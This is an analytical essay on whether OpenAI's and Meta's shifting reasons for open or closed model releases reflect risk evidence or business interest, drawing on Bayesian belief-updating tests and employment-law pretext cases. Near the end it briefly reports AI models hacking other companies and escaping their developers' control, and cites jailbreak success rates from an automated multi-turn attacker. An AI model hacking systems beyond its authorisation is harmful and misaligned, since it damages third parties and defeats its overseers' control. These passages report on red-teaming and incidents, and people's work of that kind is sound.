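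A steady drift towards self-interest is suspicious because it is predictable. If a company's view of risk kept moving towards whatever its business needed, an outsider could predict the next change from commercial news alone. The company's staff could predict it too, and if they were reasoning well, they would already have adjusted their view to account for it.

Still, honest learning can produce a long run of small changes in a convenient direction. Suppose a company has released a model and has a 5% chance each quarter of discovering serious misuse. It should initially put the chance of a clean year at about 81%. After one quiet quarter the figure should rise to 86%, then to 90%, then to 95%. A rational company would therefore have an 81% chance of drifting steadily towards the view that suited it. If a self-serving company would have drifted that way for certain, the drift is only weak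 evidence of self-interest, favouring it by about 1.2 to 1. The rational company's small gains in confidence are balanced by the other 19% of cases, in which an incident cuts its confidence to zero. An outsider looking for bias should therefore examine many companies or many separate questions, and check whether large, unwelcome changes of mind ever occur.

### How far a rational belief should move

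Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derived a further consequence of this balance in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measured a belief's movement as the sum of its squared changes. They measured the uncertainty of a belief with probability p as p(1−p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the person is sure either way. For a rational believer, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she will eventually learn the answer, her total expected movement equals her starting uncertainty.

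One of their examples uses two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

The proof is one line of algebra. When a belief goes from p to q, its movement minus its fall in uncertainty is (2p−1)(p−q). A rational believer expects q to equal p on average, so the expected value of this expression is zero.

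Suppose an AI company reports its probability that opening a certain model would lead to a serious attack within five years, and its successive estimates are 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The estimate changes by 0.4 three times. Squaring each change gives 0.16, so the total movement is 0.48. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. The movement is three times the drop in uncertainty, which looks like overreaction, or like a company saying whatever suits it at the time.

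One such path proves little, because the rule holds only on average. With a starting belief of 0.5, the simplest bound allows a rational believer to reach a movement of 0.48 up to 52% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a total movement of about 2.1 on a single path is enough to reject rationality at the usual 5% level, and their numerical work suggests that 1.3 is enough. Too little movement on one path is even less informative. In the clean-year example, the company does nothing wrong, yet it becomes certain with a total movement of less than 0.01. For their main test, which pools many paths, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, or about seven paths with a movement of 0.48 each.

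Their data were far richer than anything AI companies publish. They examined forecasts by more than three thousand people about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. These forecasters presumably had no business interest in most of the answers, so excess movement is a sign of faulty reasoning in general and only weak evidence of commercial motives.

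The test can also entirely miss a drift in one direction, which is the pattern that matters most here, because it detects beliefs that swing back towards 0.5 too often. If every company started at 0.5 and moved to 0.75, anyone could have predicted the change, but movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.0625, so the companies would pass the test. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that a variant could be better at detecting motivated beliefs, but its user must know in advance which belief the person would like to hold. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence also passes the test, because her beliefs look like those of a rational person who never received it. A company that avoids running an unwelcome experiment would pass for the same reason.

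A more basic difficulty in applying any version of the test to AI companies is that it needs a fixed proposition that is either true or false. "Opening this model will lead to a serious attack within five years" would qualify, but companies seldom attach probabilities to such statements. Each new model also changes the question, so different verdicts on two models need not mean a change of mind. Estimates of expected harm can't replace these probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be the likely result of rational learning unless we also know how uncertain the person was or how large the outcome could be. A company could make itself testable by publishing its probability for the same dated proposition every year.

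### Shifting explanations in court

American courts have long judged organisations that change their reasons. US law forbids employers to dismiss or reject people because of race, age or national origin, among other grounds. An accused employer usually gives a lawful reason for its decision, and the worker can then try to show that this reason is a pretext rather than the real one. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, lists "inconsistent or shifting explanations" among the facts that may support a finding that an employer retaliated against someone for complaining.

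*Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears Roebuck and Company* concerned Francisco Santana, a Mexican-born man who had worked in store security for Sears in California for ten years. In 1996 a Sears store in North Carolina offered him a similar job and then did not hire him, although it hired a white woman with no security experience. Sears told the EEOC that it had no hours available. In 1999 its staff testified that the store manager had blocked the appointment because she had confused Santana with someone accused of sexual harassment. The appeals court held that giving different justifications at different times was "in and of itself, probative of pretext", and that a jury could infer from the lateness of the last one that Sears had made it up afterwards.

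"Probative" evidence makes a conclusion more likely without proving it, so the court was in effect describing a likelihood ratio above 1. The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far the inference can go in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), about a 57-year-old supervisor whose employer said it had dismissed him for keeping poor attendance records. The court ruled that jurors who find the employer's explanation false may, but need not, infer discrimination, provided the worker has made a basic case for it. It reasoned that discrimination may be the most likely explanation left, especially since the employer is best placed to say what the real reason was. The ruling still leaves room for other explanations, and anyone who rejects an AI company's stated reason should do the same.

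Contradictions carry the most weight. In *Hall v. Coal Bed Services Inc* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of two Black labourers who lost their jobs after refusing a drug test. Their employer first told the EEOC that the test was random. A supervisor later testified that he had ordered it because an employee reported seeing the two men smoking marijuana. The judges reasoned that either the company had not told the EEOC the whole truth or its later story was untrue. The contradiction was one of six items of evidence that together justified sending the case to a jury. Another was that the company quickly took back a white colleague who had refused the same test.

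Courts treat added detail differently. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Tidwell v. Carter Products* (1998), a company said it had eliminated a 50-year-old salesman's job in a reorganisation, but an internal memo also mentioned a "performance issue". The court held that poor performance was at most an additional, undisclosed reason, and overturned a jury's verdict for the salesman. The same court followed this distinction in January 2026. The Employer Handbook's *Shifting Reasons and Skipped Steps* (2026) describes how three brothers argued that a construction company had wavered between blaming a late return from lunch and a declining work ethic. The judges found that the lunch was an example of the wider complaint. They also held that it mattered whether the manager believed the brothers were late, not whether he was right. By that standard, a motivated belief about risk would probably count as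 an honest reason.

Contradicting an earlier reason is stronger evidence of dishonesty than adding to it. Truthful people often add details or mention a second reason later, so an honest company is nearly as likely to elaborate as a dishonest one, and the likelihood ratio is close to one. Truthful people less often give two accounts of the same event that cannot both be true. When Meta's Alexandr Wang mentioned performance in October, he added to the biological risk he had cited in June without contradicting it. Meta would have contradicted itself if it had said in June that performance played no part.

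The employment cases all compare two accounts of one past decision, whereas AI companies usually give a new reason for a new decision about a new model. An observer therefore has to check that two statements concern the same decision before treating a difference between them as a shift. The courts' procedure also differs from estimating probability. In *Hall*, the judges were deciding only whether a jury could find for the workers, and the rules required them to resolve the conflict between the company's two stories in the workers' favour. An outside observer of an AI company has no such rule and must consider how probable each story is.

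## OpenAI's reasons for staged release, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, notes that no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument in public at the time. OpenAI has since given away one language model, sold access to the next, kept the design of a third secret and then published weights again. It cited risk at nearly every step, so each stated reason can be compared with the evidence and the company's products at the time.

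### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released only the smallest of its four versions. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI had no cases of misuse to report. Its evidence was the text GPT-2 produced, which was reasonable about half the time on topics common in the training data. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months.

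In Shevlane's interviews, a senior OpenAI employee he calls Cameron remembered generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport, and colleagues saying not to release the model before the November 2018 US elections. Cameron said that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because of the risk of misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". According to the interviews, staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to caution before it mattered. They had also seen Google researchers mention realistic long articles as an exciting use of a related method, and they wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did. In its February announcement, OpenAI hinted at the symbolic motive by saying that the field would eventually need publication norms, but it did not mention Google.

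OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with no product, so withholding GPT-2 protected no sales. But it would soon need money, and in March 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. Publicity could help OpenAI attract investors and recruits. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and that OpenAI had given selected news outlets a demonstration version of the model it was withholding from everyone else.

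Others objected without questioning OpenAI's honesty. The Gradient's open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to publish the model. The magazine also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that researchers had to start considering misuse. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model. One researcher mockingly pointed out that GPT-2 had improved on the previous record for predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points.

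The suspicion that OpenAI's warning was hype is hard to test because, as Shevlane observes, a laboratory cannot warn that it has built something new and dangerous without also claiming to have built something new. An honest warning and a stunt would both have produced headlines. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. It spent the next nine months negotiating with research partners, monitoring forums and publishing results that complicated its own account, which a company that wanted only attention had little reason to do.

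### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May 2019, when it published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. It said this medium-sized model carried much less risk than the largest one, and that many others could already train something similar. In February it had said only that it was not releasing the trained model. In August, MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

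The 774-million-parameter version followed in August, with the six-month report. Most of the report's new findings were reasons for caution. Readers found GPT-2's articles nearly as credible as real ones, and software could not reliably detect them. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing methods were in the low to mid 90s. OpenAI released the larger model anyway and did not explain which consideration had outweighed these results.

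OpenAI gave a fuller account in November, when it released the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI wrote that the small increase over the August version made it more inclined to release the full model. But it also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and obtained propaganda for four ideologies.

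The clearest change of belief appears in the accompanying study, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI had monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and OpenAI found no sign that they had written any code. The researchers attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had died down by mid-May. They concluded that threats from less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". That conclusion did not extend to intelligence services or sophisticated criminals, whom they could not observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with such models.

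By November, however, withholding the full model would have achieved little. Shevlane followed the attempts to reproduce it, which he estimates would have cost between $25,000 and $50,000 in computing:

- In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news. They held back the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Its lead author thought that secrecy was the greater danger, because it kept defenders from studying the model.
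- In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 in about 200 hours with free computing from Google, although his copy proved much weaker than the original. OpenAI's head of policy told him about Russian disinformation and did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, did. He told Leahy that GPT-2 was fairly harmless but that a habit of caution would matter later, and Leahy kept his model private.
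- In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model of the same size and nearly the same quality as the full GPT-2.
- In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one.

Cameron admitted to Shevlane that these copies had contributed to the decision to release. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that secrecy no longer worked because "motivated actors can still replicate results". OpenAI had therefore learned that casual misuse was less imminent than it had feared, and that its restriction was no longer keeping the capability out of anyone's hands. Only the first lesson is about danger, and OpenAI's shorter accounts tend to mention only that one. In its 2024 submission to the US government, for example, OpenAI attributed its confidence to the absence of significant misuse and did not mention the copies.

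### Selling access to GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. People generally could not tell its news articles from real ones, so the fears of 2019 now had a firmer basis. In June OpenAI began selling access to the model through its API. It cited revenue, control over misuse and wider access as reasons for not publishing the weights. On access, it wrote that the model was so expensive to run that smaller businesses would get more from a paid service than from a download.

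OpenAI's safety reason for withholding GPT-3 was that it wanted to be able to change access later. That reason did not depend on any finding that GPT-3 was too dangerous to publish, and it applies to almost any new model, including GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released seven months earlier. OpenAI replied to this objection that an API let it approve customers and review each application before it launched, but an API would have given it the same control over GPT-2.

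GPT-3's size also made it harder to copy than GPT-2. Copies of GPT-2 appeared within months, but by February 2022 EleutherAI, a volunteer group in which Leahy was a leading member, had published only a model one ninth the size of GPT-3. Keeping the weights private could now hold off both misuse and competitors for years, which strengthened both the safety case and the business case for doing so.

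Shevlane's interviews suggest that both motives were present, in different people. The API began around January 2020 as an internal tool that let more staff experiment with the model. Then people noticed that it might be good enough to sell, and Cameron recalled that the agreement with Microsoft gave OpenAI "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Another employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, saw the API as finishing what GPT-2 had started. Shevlane does not claim to know whether protection against misuse was the plan or a bonus of the business strategy.

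### Misuse in forms that OpenAI had not expected

The API let OpenAI see what customers did, which it could not do in 2019. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and that political disinformation, the danger it had prepared for most carefully, was only part of the problem. As examples of misuse it had underestimated, the company cited advertisements for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

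OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A trial with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI seems to have changed its view because of the evidence, since a company inventing a flattering story would be less likely to say that its forecast had been wrong and its precaution ineffective.

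OpenAI could have found little disinformation because there was little, or because its detectors missed it. A careful influence operation is harder to catch than a spammer sending thousands of similar requests, because it looks like ordinary writing. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's finding because the company was still only exploring whether to publish statistics on incidents.

According to the same report, OpenAI had ended the waiting list for the API after "building more confidence" in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. More customers also meant more revenue. The confidence and the commercial gain came at about the same time, and the public record does not show which came first.

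### GPT-4 and the admission about competition

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months after its chatbot ChatGPT had become a worldwide success and while rivals were hurrying to respond. This time it withheld all information about the model's size, training data and computing, as well as the weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

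Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune journalist Kahn (2023) that the company's secrecy was primarily due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason once models could easily do great harm. He kept to this order in April, when he said in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) that present capabilities were not that high but that it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models.

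The commercial half of this explanation is easy to believe, because a company that wanted to appear purely cautious would have mentioned only safety. OpenAI had taken its name from a promise to share research, and admitting that it now kept secrets from competitors drew ridicule.

Sutskever's other remark from that week is harder to classify. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he said of OpenAI's early openness (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, would be too powerful to give away, and he expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years. But OpenAI was founded in 2015 to build AGI and had always expected it to be enormously powerful. In the quoted remark, Sutskever named no discovery about risk that had led him to a new conclusion.

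### The dispute over GPT-2's history

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new account of why it had withheld GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. The only way to prepare for that was to practice by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which people would learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It therefore argued that releasing models, a practice it calls iterative deployment, "aids rather than opposes safety".

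Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected within days. In comments that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said "none of it" had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He thought the new account of this history made caution look alarmist and shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to delay a release. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

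The 2019 documents support Brundage on the main point. In its February announcement, OpenAI did not give a sudden arrival of AGI as a reason for staged release. It listed ordinary harms, such as spam and fake news, that people were already causing by other means. Solaiman and colleagues explained that OpenAI used findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which makes sense only if change is gradual and a larger model behaves somewhat like a smaller one. OpenAI did not mention a sudden jump in its later accounts either. In 2020 it described malicious use as one of its key concerns about GPT-2, and in 2024 it described a staged release that had given people time to assess the model.

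However, Brundage slightly overstates OpenAI's consistency. OpenAI did not describe GPT-2's release as staged until May 2019, so the plan he calls entirely consistent took shape after the first decision. He also had a personal stake because he co-wrote the May update, the November study and the 2022 report on misuse.

OpenAI's account has some support, mostly from outside its published documents. The "symbolic" motive that Cameron described was a kind of rehearsal for more dangerous models, and the February announcement presented the decision as an experiment from which the field could learn. Cameron even spoke of "discontinuous jumps in capability", in a remark that Shevlane places at the head of his chapter on GPT-3, but the phrase describes surprising advances from one model to the next, not the sudden arrival of AGI. The evidence fits a company that was practising for the future and worried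 about misuse in the present, not one whose caution followed from a theory it has since abandoned.

Nine months without serious abuse do not show that the caution was "outsized" or that waiting was a mistake. If staff in February 2019 had correctly put the chance of serious abuse at 10%, the most likely outcome would still have been that none occurred. The delay also cost little, since OpenAI had nothing to sell.

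By 2025, delaying a release risked losing ground to competitors. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model that January, and Altman conceded that it reduced OpenAI's lead. A history that made past caution look naive suited a company under pressure to release quickly. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications" for departing from its earlier standards. The post also contains evidence against this impression, since OpenAI wrote that it might limit future models to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only an AI system's products and not the system itself.

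### Persuasion, open weights and the word "safely"

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The earlier version tracked persuasion as one of four severe risks, alongside cyberattacks, autonomous operation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new one left persuasion to other policies, such as a ban on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning. OpenAI said it would reserve the framework for risks that met certain criteria, including that the harm be severe and either sudden or irreversible.

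The persuasion category grew out of the original worry about GPT-2, and OpenAI had some grounds for moving it. Six years of monitoring had found plenty of spam and fraud but no disaster caused by machine-written propaganda. But OpenAI justified the change by the criteria and did not cite these findings. Its own tests had also found some risk, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three risks. The change therefore removed the category in which that model had come closest to a restriction.

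The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. A sound argument for this rule, which OpenAI had encountered in 2019, is that a restriction prevents less harm when the same capability is available elsewhere. But a company that feared losing customers to less careful competitors would want the same rule.

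On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It said the models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries, let customers run AI on their own machines, and spread technology built on democratic values. It also reported a new kind of safety test, in which its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might after downloading it. The resulting model still fell short of the framework's "high" level. The researchers added that existing open models were nearly as capable in biology, so the release would add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

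This is evidence about risk, and it addresses the objection that safeguards on a downloaded model can be stripped away, but it came after OpenAI had changed direction. Altman had said in January, soon after DeepSeek's release, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, and by 1 April Fortune (2025) was reporting the plan for an open model. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, explained the commercial logic to Fortune. He said that value was moving from models to the systems businesses build around them, and that open weights would give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want ChatGPT or its API.

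The tests could still have stopped the release, and Altman postponed it in July to allow more of them. But they cannot explain why OpenAI wanted an open model. The reversal was also partial, since two days after publishing the weights, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its most capable model, as a closed product. Sutskever, the company's most prominent opponent of openness, had left in 2024, before his prediction about what would be obvious to everyone could be tested.

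The last change is to OpenAI's stated mission, which American non-profits describe in an annual tax filing. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, it gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and commentators noticed that the word "safely" had been removed.

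The missing word is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had used nearly the same sentence about benefiting all of humanity in its 2018 charter, which also predicted less publishing for safety reasons, and it repeated the sentence in March 2025 while calling safety "core to our mission". It may simply have updated the tax form to match its wording elsewhere. The other deletion is stronger evidence about incentives. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave its investors ordinary shares in a for-profit company, after which it could hardly describe itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return.

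### Sorting the changes

The table groups the changes by what accompanied them. "Risk evidence" means that when OpenAI made the change, it had a finding about danger or about whether a restriction still worked.

| Change | Risk evidence | Commercial change |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly new risk evidence** | | |
| Release of the larger GPT-2 models, 2019 | Little misuse found; others had copied the model | New investors, but no product to protect |
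| **Mainly a commercial change** | | |
| Secrecy about GPT-4, 2023 | None cited; safety was mostly a reason for later models | Rivals racing to match ChatGPT |
| New account of GPT-2, March 2025 | None about GPT-2 | Pressure from DeepSeek and others |
| Rule on rivals' releases, April 2025 | None cited | The same pressure |
| New mission wording, November 2025 | None | Conversion to a conventional for-profit structure |
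| **Both** | | |
| Paid access to GPT-3, 2020 | More convincing fake news; copying had become harder | First product; Microsoft's investment |
| End of the API waiting list, by March 2022 | Two years of observed misuse | More paying customers |
| Persuasion dropped from the framework, April 2025 | Years of monitoring, though OpenAI did not cite it | Fewer obstacles to release |
| Open weights, August 2025 | Tests on a deliberately harmful version | Customers turning to open models |

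The only change in the first group dates from before OpenAI had anything to sell. OpenAI may have kept learning after it began selling models in 2020, but a company that sells models has a commercial interest in every decision about releasing them, so even an honest change would have coincided with some business motive. The coincidence is therefore weak evidence in any single case.

The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of OpenAI's incentives. OpenAI gave its model away when it had no product, closed its models when it began to sell them, and partly reopened them when free models threatened its sales. Someone who knew only the business news could have guessed each change. But three changes are a small sample, and the same person would not have predicted that OpenAI would report its own failed precautions in 2022, or that it would try to make its own model dangerous before giving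 it away.

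## Meta's reasons for open weights, 2023 to 2026

Advertising brought in more than 97% of Meta's revenue in 2024, so the company could afford to give its models away without losing the kind of sales OpenAI had been making since 2020. Mark Zuckerberg argued for years that openness made AI safer. In 2025 he warned that Meta might have to withhold some models, and in 2026 Meta kept one model closed and published a newer version of it six months later.

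### Free models from an advertising company

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama models to researchers who applied for the weights. It said that few outsiders could study large models, which slowed work on problems such as bias and misinformation. To prevent misuse, it approved applicants case by case and barred commercial use. The weights leaked about a week later.

In July 2023 Meta let anyone download Llama 2 and let almost any business use it. Zuckerberg now said that openness improved safety because more people could find and fix a model's faults. Meta had learned from the leak of its first Llama model that vetting users did not keep a model contained, and the leak had caused no known disaster. Meta was also well behind OpenAI, and a free model could attract developers it had no other way to reach. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask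 permission, which affected Meta's largest competitors and hardly anyone else.

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open weights in July 2024, in a public letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta published it alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed nearly as well as the best closed models. He argued that outsiders could examine open models, and that large institutions with more computing power could hold off criminals who had the same software. He wrote that a safety test should start from whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick internet search would. He also thought that closing American models would leave power with a few companies and would not keep the models from China, whose spies could steal them.

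Zuckerberg was equally frank in the letter about Meta's interests. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He expected outside developers to improve Llama. He also pointed out that Meta did not sell access to its models, so openness did not undercut its revenue as it would OpenAI's. This suggests that Meta's position might change if it started to sell access, or if it had a model that competitors would gain a lot from copying.

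### A warning in 2025

Meta's standing fell within a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traced the decline from Llama 3's dominance among open models to the failure of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was meant to be Meta's largest model. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the tests used to rank it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

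The next month Zuckerberg published a short essay on "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves individuals. As Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025), Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about what to open-source, a change that suggested Meta might retreat from openness. He described a danger from future models, much as Sutskever had in 2023, and cited no test result.

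On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg gave investors a fuller explanation. He said that Meta's thinking had not particularly changed and that it had always kept some models closed. He repeated the safety concern, but added that the largest models were impractical for most outsiders to run and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. Mills would have expected the commercial reason to come up in front of shareholders. His remarks show that Meta was weighing competition nine months before it closed a model, though they do not prove that the safety reason was false.

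### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta launched Muse Spark in its own assistant on 8 April 2026 and offered selected partners a private preview of an API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any customer could buy. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta called the model competitive but admitted gaps in coding and long autonomous tasks. It also reported that its rebuilt training methods could match the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier open model, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

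The launch post gave no reason for withholding the weights and said only that the model fell within safe margins "given its deployment context". Meta's safety report recorded the high biological risk later that month, but Wang did not cite that risk as the reason for withholding the weights until June.

On launch day Zuckerberg also promised "new open source models" in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). This counts against the idea that Meta abandoned openness in April and returned to it in August when it needed a new story for its business.

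Meta's business changed in between. On 9 July it introduced Muse Spark 1.1 together with the Meta Model API for outside developers. Advertising still paid for nearly everything, but Zuckerberg could no longer say, as he had in 2024, that Meta did not sell access to its models.

### Concentrated power and Chinese rivals

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower", so Meta could publish the weights under its existing rules.

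In his essay of the same day, Zuckerberg proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, the essay's other main argument was that American open models had to beat Chinese ones from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign models and instead wanted Washington to remove obstacles for American developers. Nolan saw this as a political argument for government support, at a time when Meta's models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

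Both arguments had already appeared in the 2024 letter. Recent evidence suggested that the risk had grown. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of Meta's own had done so days before the essay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable. The hacks do not settle whether weights should be open, because these models escaped control while their developers still held them. But if new evidence had driven Meta's return to openness, Zuckerberg would probably have cited evidence that the danger had shrunk.

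Critics disagreed about how much Zuckerberg's self-interest mattered. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about open source, which Lane considered important for defending voting and benefits systems against AI-assisted hacking. Lane added that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even open ones.

Meta had promised in August to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. When it released version 1.3 on 2 September, Constantin reported that Meta had not decided whether to release that model's weights. Wang called 1.3 better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every Chinese model. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both with closed weights. Meta was close to the front again. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only two points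 ahead of Muse Wonder Full on a widely used index of general ability.

Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open. Wang said Meta was keeping its strongest models closed for reasons of safety and what Kitson rendered as "performance". Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), a Chinese news report, has "capability" instead. The second reason could mean that more capable models are more dangerous, or that Meta does not give away its best product. Wang also thought it very important to keep opening good models. He told reporters that he expected open models to dominate and wanted the centre of that work to stay in the United States. He welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

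### From the closed model to the open one

Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, as the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) infers that Meta gave 1.2 further safety training and that this lowered its score on the same index by about one point. Four things could have changed since Meta held back the first version in April.

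The underlying capability of Muse Spark 1.2 probably still concerned Meta's testers. The first version was rated "high risk", and test results for related models give no reason to expect a lower rating for a later one. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same ratings to a version that reasons for longer. In October, according to Riley, Meta still could not rule out high risk for Muse Wonder Full without safeguards. Glimmer scored lower, but it is a far smaller model.

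Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds but gave no figures. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. Meta had also published the first Muse Spark report after launch, 20 days later, but it could have withdrawn that model if readers had found a mistake, whereas it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

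Even a full report may not allow a clean comparison. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the version that governed the April decision, says that the company has no fixed set of evaluations for every model. By October Meta had also renamed the framework. The framework lets the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model's rating, and either of them can approve its deployment. As chief AI officer, Wang therefore helps decide whether a model is too dangerous to open while also leading Meta's effort to catch its rivals. He may judge honestly, but his incentives could easily influence what he believes about the risk.

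Meta's safeguards did change. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives high refusal rates for the first model, including 98% on a set of dangerous biological requests. But the testers measured those rates on the complete system, and the model by itself was less robust. On a broader test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several messages succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

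The card for Muse Spark Open, which Lambert quotes, describes extra training to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". This is the right kind of improvement for a model that people can download. The card also recommends adding further guardrails, but a criminal would ignore that advice.

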